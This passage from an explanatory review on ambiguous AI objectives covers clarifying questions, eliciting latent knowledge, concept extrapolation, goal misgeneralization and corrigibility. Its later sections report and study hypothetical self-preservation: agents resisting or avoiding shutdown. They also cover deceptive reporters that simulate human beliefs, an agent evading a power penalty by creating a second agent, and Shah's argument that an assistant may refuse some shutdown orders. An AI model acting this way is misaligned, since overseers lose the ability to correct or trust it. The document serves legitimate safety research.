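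The harness affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the same five models, agents asked in 26.6% of runs on the incomplete tasks with a harness called NullClaw, and in between 8.5% and 10.7% with each of the other three. How often a model asks can therefore change a great deal without any change to the model. Most of the variation comes from NullClaw, though, so the result doesn't show that harnesses in general matter more than models.

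### Learning which questions to ask

An assistant that asks more questions may not ask about the right things. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to use a limited number of questions well. They chose image generation because a short request for a picture always leaves out most of what the user has in mind.

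The training starts from a very detailed description of a photograph, which a language model splits into separate details, such as the colour of a car or the position of a cat. The program hides between 1 and 15 of them and turns the rest into an ordinary request. The assistant sees only the request and may ask one question for each hidden detail, although it doesn't know how many there are. A simulated user with the full description answers, but is instructed not to volunteer anything. The assistant then writes its own description of the picture, and the reward is

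hidden details in the final description / all hidden details

The assistant goes through 32 conversations about each request. Training reinforces the conversations that recover more than the average for that request and discourages the rest. Details guessable from the request appear in most of the final descriptions, so they raise the average and give no conversation an advantage. Training therefore favours questions that uncover something the assistant could not have guessed.

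Real users may lose patience, so the researchers also trained a version with a simulated user who could stop answering at any time. If the limit is B questions, the probability that this user answers at most b of them is

(b / B)^1.5

With a limit of ten, there is a 35% chance that the user answers no more than five.

On 78 new pictures with a patient user, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the improvement came from the questions and not from better guesses. Training with an impatient user brought no advantage when the model was tested with impatient users. It recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with a patient user.

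When they could choose how many questions to ask, both versions usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Their training had always used a fixed number of questions, so they had not been trained to decide when to stop.

The researchers then asked 76 people to reproduce photographs by describing them to an assistant. Each person wrote a request and then answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The figures are averages per picture.

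| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Improvement in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant improved the pictures about twice as much with fewer questions and in less time, although both improvements were small. Its questions were about 21 words longer on average. The training limited the number of questions but not their length, which favored putting more into each one. The most common fault that Pu and colleagues' reviewer found in agents' questions was asking several things at once. A limit on words or on the user's time might produce questions that are easier to answer.

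People in this study could look at the correct picture throughout. The method also needs a complete description so that it can hide some of the details, and it trains the assistant to fill gaps rather than notice rival readings. One short question about film B would settle what the film request means. To ask it, the assistant must first notice that the request has two readings, and the reward for recall trains that skill more directly. Nobody seems to have combined the two methods, for example by training a model to list the readings and then ask the one question that best separates them.

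### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should treat instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's guidance in October 2026, which is now based on faithfulness to human intent. Under this guidance, models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. OpenAI also wants models to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement when the instructions don't cover a situation.

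For the film request, the instruction is a clear signal about A, C and D but not about B, so the guidance directs the model to the context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants. If the user had just said that they were comparing films that cost 20M to make, the model could apply the budget to both genres without asking. Using context avoids unnecessary questions, but it also gives the model more ways to be confidently wrong, especially if it remembers a conversation that had a different purpose.

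The document also has a chain of command, which settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It helps less with the film request, which is a single instruction from one person with two meanings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A request with two equally plausible and harmless readings would be a better test, because the model would only have to weigh the benefit of asking against the interruption to the user.

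OpenAI does not say that its models already behave this way. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's current models do not fully reflect the new guidance, and it is exploring new training methods to help them do so.

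## Does waiting remove the problem or move it?

A user shown two lists of films can settle the request by picking one. A system that acts for months in changing conditions has more opportunities to go wrong. Even if it keeps several readings open for someone to choose among later, it can fail in four ways.

1. The candidate set does not contain the intended reading.
2. The set contains it, but the developer or user picks another candidate.
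3. The system does harm before anyone has chosen.
4. The chosen reading becomes ambiguous again in a later situation.

Some invented numbers show how the first two combine. Suppose a learner that settles on a single reading is wrong half the time. Another learner keeps a candidate set that misses the intended reading 20% of the time. When the set does contain it, someone picks the wrong candidate 5% of the time. This learner is wrong in

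0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05

or 24% of cases. If the set misses the intended reading half the time, the total is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.05, or 52.5%, which is worse than having no candidate set at all. With a selection error of 5%, the set has to miss less than about 47% of the time to be an improvement.

The 52.5% figure holds only if nobody notices when the intended reading is missing. If people notice in half of those cases that no candidate fits, and stop the system, the figure falls to 27.5%. But a 5% chance of serious harm during the wait, before the choice is made, would raise the 24% to about 28%.

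### When people cannot judge the deciding cases

The easiest way to choose between candidates is to ask a person about the cases on which they disagree. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem in which people are fooled in those same cases. Its example is the SmartVault, a security system that guards a diamond.

1. A *predictor* takes the camera's video so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
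2. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans that lead to good-looking ones.
3. The developer adds a head called the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"
4. People train the reporter on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer.

The reporter is needed because a plan can produce a good-looking video by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict what the camera would show afterwards.

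Two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's account of events into terms people use. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | no | yes |

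People can supply reliable answers only for the first two rows, so both reporters have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues add that mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator does not.

Finding both reporters does not solve this. They disagree only on the third row, so a developer following the usual procedure would ask a person about that row. The person watches the video, sees a diamond and answers "yes", which selects the human simulator.

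The developer may know something else that identifies the right head, as in Daniels and colleagues' diamond task, where tampering could only make a stolen diamond look safe. But for many questions, the developer doesn't know which direction the error would take. For example, if two heads disagree about whether a medical treatment caused a recovery, neither answer is more suspect by default.

Finding the direct translator may be hard too. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* explain how the main kinds could fail. One idea was to train many reporters and keep those that agree with the rest. This helps only if some of them are already direct translators, and if training favours human simulators, selecting for agreement will favour them too. Another was to show each reporter a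 random part of the predictor's calculations, hoping that some parts would be enough for translation but not for simulation. If simulation needs much less information, any part that allows translation will probably allow simulation too. A third was to train on the answers of increasingly careful judges and hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead learn to imitate a judge who is slightly more careful than the last one but can still be fooled.

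The Alignment Research Center thinks that getting even one direct translator into the collection would achieve most of the value, so it treats the first of the four failures as the main one here. Its researchers also reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, even if that case is unlikely. The counterexamples therefore show that these methods aren't guaranteed to work, though they may still work often. ACE's results on the diamond task are some evidence that they can work, at least for small models and fairly simple tampering.

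### When a settled concept splits again

Suppose labelling a desert cow has settled the original example in favour of the animal. The software then sees a life-size plastic cow outside a restaurant. "Looks like a cow" and "is a living cow" gave the same label to every source and target photograph, so nothing in the photographs led the search to treat them as separate candidates. The developer chose correctly but now has the same kind of problem.

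Stuart Armstrong, who led the CoinRun experiment with two candidate rewards, calls this *model splintering*. When a new situation requires a more detailed model of the world, a single category in the old model splits into several in the new one. Similarly, a child in a stable society may learn a single idea of being well behaved, then discover in adolescence that "lawful" and "good" can conflict. Armstrong's research programme, *concept extrapolation*, aims to have AI systems generate the possible extensions of an old concept and then choose among them or act cautiously under all of them.

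One of Armstrong's examples is a system that learns from videos of happy people. "Make people happy" (R₁) and "make videos of happy people" (R₂) both fit the data. If nobody is available to choose, Armstrong suggests maximising a conservative mixture such as

log R₁ + log R₂

Suppose the system has ten units of resources, and each unit earns one point under whichever reading it serves. The sum of the two rewards is ten however the system divides the units, so it could put everything into videos. The sum of the logarithms is highest when each reading gets five units, and it falls without limit as either share approaches zero. Multiplying one reward by ten only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the best division stays the same, which avoids the scale problem that affects averaging. But the rewards have to be positive, and someone still has to choose each reward's zero point.

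The compromise wastes more resources as the set of readings grows. If only one of ten readings is intended, an equal split puts nine-tenths of the resources into things nobody wanted. If the intended reading isn't in the set, it gets resources only by accident.

Armstrong argues that many other problems in AI safety have the same form, including failures of the safeguards themselves. One safeguard, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises a system for actions that change how well it could achieve a range of other goals. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) uses it in its experiments. The penalty is meant to stop the system from gaining too much power, but Armstrong constructed, with some difficulty, a case in which the system got round it by creating a second agent. The formula matches the everyday idea of power in ordinary settings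 but not in this case.

Grouping these problems together is useful if a method that extends one concept can extend the others. The demonstrations involve pictures, games and short texts, so that remains a hope. A person could choose between the CoinRun candidates by looking at two images. It is much less clear how a system would show a person two versions of an abstract concept from its own model of the world. A capable system might work out how to explain the difference, but the developer would then be relying on its honesty, which the question was partly meant to check.

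Sometimes there may be no answer to find. Armstrong accepts that a concept such as liberty may have no single correct extension. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a stronger version of this point about assistance games, models in which a person and an AI system share one reward that only the person knows at the start. It argues that if human values are truly incommensurable, the "true utility function" the system is trying to estimate does not exist. It also points out that a reward inferred from behaviour in today's environment may stop applying once the AI system changes that environment.

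Preferences can also change without the system's influence. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) models a person whose preference can differ from one round to the next and an assistant that sees only the person's actions. In such cases the person decides the intended reading at the time, so an earlier answer may be out of date. Asking the person again is still better than guessing, provided the system has not influenced what they now want.

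### When the reward is right but the agent learns something else

Even if the developer chooses the right reward, the trained agent may still pursue a proxy goal, as the original CoinRun agent did. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* discusses several such cases, including an agent that earns points for collecting apples in a small world with five monsters. Shields protect it from the monsters. In the short training runs, the agent does well by collecting both apples and shields. In a longer test, the monsters eventually disappear, but the agent keeps collecting far more shields than it needs.

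At least three goals would have worked about equally well in training.

- Collect apples and shields.
- Collect apples, and collect shields while there are monsters.
- Collect five shields, then collect apples.

The agent's behaviour fits the first, which is also the simplest. Participants in the discussion guess that this is typical, because a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's weights, so more settings of the weights produce it. They propose experiments to test this.

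Choosing among candidate rewards could not have prevented the shield problem, because the reward for apples was correct. The agent needed training in a world where the monsters had gone. A second example from the discussion suggests that such training can work. An agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first it chopped regardless of how many remained, but with more training it learned to chop only when more than six were left, a more complicated rule that earned more points in the long run. Its original training had kept exposing it to the consequences of running out of trees.

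The developer has to resolve the ambiguity in the objective twice, once when choosing the reward and again when training the agent to follow it. Cases that the candidate rewards score differently are useful for both. After a person has used them to pick a reward, the developer can train the agent on them, as in the last step of the CoinRun experiment.

### Why an agent might stop deferring

An agent that expects to learn more about its objective has a reason to avoid drastic acts in the meantime. Turner and colleagues calculate how strong that reason is if a person will reveal the true reward at some unknown time. Let p be the chance of this at each step. The agent should then act as if its reward in each state were

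(1 − p) × R̄ + p × V̄

where R̄ is the state's average reward across the candidates, and V̄ is the average of the best total that the agent could achieve from there once it knew the right one. It should also discount later steps more heavily, because it may have changed course by then.

Suppose a robot can knock down a wall but cannot rebuild it. It has two equally likely readings of what its owner wants. Under one, an open room is worth 6 points a day, and under the other, it is worth -2. Leaving the wall alone is worth 0 under both. Each day of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%.

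With the wall gone, the room is worth 2 points a day on average, or 20 in total. If the robot knows the right reading while the wall is still standing, it can choose whether to knock it down, which is worth 27 on average. Waiting is therefore better if the owner has more than about a 22% chance of speaking up each day. If the chance is only 10%, waiting is worth about 14, so the robot knocks down the wall.

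Turner and colleagues prove that as the expected wait grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximise its average reward. They also warn that an agent that acts to keep its options open may prevent people from correcting it, since a correction can remove options.

The *problem of fully updated deference* is that an agent may expect to learn what it needs without letting anyone switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised it as an objection to the assistance games that Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley works on. Yudkowsky and Russell debated it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In the example used there, an agent thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The agent concludes that blue paperclips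 were wrong and considers what to do next. The numbers below are invented, and 100 is the best possible result.

| Act | What the agent expects | Result if one of its remaining readings is right | Result if neither is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess between the other two | 50 | 50 on average | 0 |
| Let people switch it off | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on, find out which is right, then act | 95 | 95 | 0 |

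If guessing and switching off were the only options, the agent would let people switch it off. But staying on to learn more has a higher expected value than either. The agent calculates the same expected values whether or not the intended reading is among its candidates, so it cannot use them to detect the case in the last column. An agent that foresees the benefit of learning more may resist being switched off while it is still uncertain.

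Russell replied that an agent could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had ruled out every other goal at the start. If the goals the agent considers omit the true one but include one that gives people 99.9% of the value, people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. Russell also argued that even continuing to observe is an act the agent should ask about, unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

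Yudkowsky answered that an agent can stop listening to people while it is still uncertain what they want. It stops when further information is no longer worth the trouble of getting, and then maximises an average over the remaining readings, which may be far from what people want. If someone did find a rule that reliably learned human values, an agent that followed it would never need correction. But the agent still wouldn't accept correction, so if a single line of code were missing, people might be unable to restore it.

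The debate is about whether an agent can end up with a wrong model that no evidence will fix. To avoid this, the agent must give the true reward some probability at the start, but that may not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a reward and its opposite can explain the same behaviour if the agent has no information about how people make mistakes. The agent could then observe people forever, keep both candidates, and act on the average of the two.

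Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, accepts that an assistant with a correct model of people would eventually refuse some orders to shut down. He thinks this is fine, and compares it to a good parent refusing to obey a toddler's furious wish for the parent to die. Shah also expects such an assistant to be very patient. If it has a billion years to do good, a thousand years spent on one question is a millionth of the total. That is worthwhile if the answer has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the rest.

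This defence assumes that the assistant's candidates and its model of human behaviour are correct, and Shah doesn't claim that anyone knows how to ensure that. A small error might still lead to disaster, though Shah doubts it would be easy to make one so bad that the assistant failed to learn that people don't want to be murdered. Shah is more concerned about deep learning, where developers don't write the program that makes the decisions but train a network until it behaves well. A network that keeps several readings open may behave the same in training as one that has settled on a single goal, so the training data may also fail to determine whether the system is uncertain at all.

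### When the agent resists correction

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an agent can be uncertain, update correctly on what people tell it, and still ignore an order to shut down. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is also called an assistance game. In the paper's example, a robot can take a safe act worth 1 or a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. A programmer's sign error makes 10% of robots believe the risky act is worth either 2 or 54.

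The faulty robot prefers the risky act under both of its candidates, so nothing the person says can change its decision, and it has no reason to obey a shutdown order. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the risky act is really worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

Carey then tries several repairs.

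| Design | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | negative |
| Separate software forces it to obey | positive (0.9 with a simple strategy) |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the order works | negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | zero, because even a sound robot shuts itself down |
| The same, with shutting down worth what the robot would otherwise have expected at that point | positive if avoiding the order costs the robot a little, negative if it gains a little |

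Checking the robot's model against people's behaviour helps with only some errors. One proposal was to have the robot obey for a trial period, and then forever if it predicted people's choices badly. Carey describes a robot that cannot distinguish a good act from a bad one. People always choose the good act, and the robot predicts this perfectly because it treats the two acts as the same. After the trial, it does the bad one every time.

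Carey's examples show that resistance is possible, and the 10% error rate is an assumption. Even so, an off switch should not depend on the candidates being right, because it is meant for situations in which something else has gone wrong. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it. Ensuring that the system has no such incentive is the difficult part, as the attempted repairs show.

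*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly gives the agent separate goals of deferring to people and keeping the off switch working, instead of relying on uncertainty to produce both. It also proves that *corrigibility* (a system's openness to correction) is logically independent of benefit to people. An agent can accept every correction and still do badly, so the intended reading still has to be found even when the off switch works.

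Developers could also train deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown would plausibly make deference stable. This training would not require a correct list of human goals. But the system could still learn the wrong goal, since "defer to people" and "defer when resistance would be caught" may lead to the same behaviour in every training case.

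A person may also be unable to steer the system to the intended reading even when it is among the candidates. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A, but the robot starts out 80% sure they want B.

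The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the robot's belief in A rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)

or one third. The robot still thinks B is likelier and puts its block on top, which completes B. Starting with a block on top would not have helped, because that fits only B. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, the person has no move that leads to A.

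The robot can avoid this by asking what a person would do to make their goal clear. Someone who wanted B could remove doubt by putting a block on top, so a block at the side signals A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works in one step if each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. Their evidence comes from calculations on the block example. A person who isn't trying to signal could mislead the robot, and in many settings it would be simpler to let people say which goal they want.

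A system may also lose the ability to understand a correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that can modify themselves to perform better on a narrow measure. Such an agent might discard concepts like consent or deception because they seem redundant for earning reward. It would then treat later corrections that depend on those concepts as noise or isolated exceptions. A candidate set that contains the intended reading today therefore needs some protection from later training.

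### What the wait can gain

Moving a problem can still be progress if it makes the problem easier. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Russell compared the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can do that mentally, but someone can write down a method and prove that it works. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than a full description of them, but added that nobody knows such a rule.

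For ordinary systems, the clearest gain is that a second candidate can flag an error that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as a desert cow labelled "camel". This can help even if the intended reading is missing, as long as some candidate disagrees where the system would otherwise go wrong. Suppose the set contains the background rule and the "either" rule, which accepts a cow or grass. They disagree about a cow on sand, so a person will see it and can correct the label. They both label a camel on grass "cow", so that mistake stays hidden.

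A developer can also repeat the procedure each time a concept splits. Suppose this happens three times and, as in the invented numbers used earlier, a single-reading learner is right half the time in each case, while a learner with a candidate set is right 76% of the time. If the cases are independent, the single-reading learner gets all three right 12.5% of the time, and the learner with a candidate set does so 44% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the learner with a candidate set still gets at least one wrong more than half the time. A system that will face many such splits therefore needs either much better searches or a way for people to undo mistakes. Keeping the rejected candidates makes mistakes easier to undo, because a developer who chose wrongly can go back to them.

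The strongest evidence that narrowing can work with a huge number of possible goals comes from the building game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a house whose design only the person could see. There were more than 10^400 possible goals, too many to list, so the assistant estimated the probability of each type of block at every position in the building area. It also predicted what the person would do next, and used both predictions to plan its own actions.

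A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task, apparently because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The table compares the new assistant with one trained to imitate an expert human helper. The person being helped was a simulation based partly on recordings of real players.

| | House completed | Actions by the person | Share built by the assistant |
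|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| With the imitating assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| With AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero responded well to corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, that single action ruled out many readings of the objective, and the assistant removed the other extra blocks itself.

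The game avoids most of the failures described above. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the right kind of goal was always among those it could consider. Players could quickly see whether a block was wrong and easily remove it. The goal also stayed the same until the house was finished. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in the same way, with a description of the user's task as the hidden goal and another language model to judge whether the chatbot has completed the task. Such a chatbot would have a reason to ask questions. But the judge would have to interpret the task description, and a description in ordinary language can have several readings.
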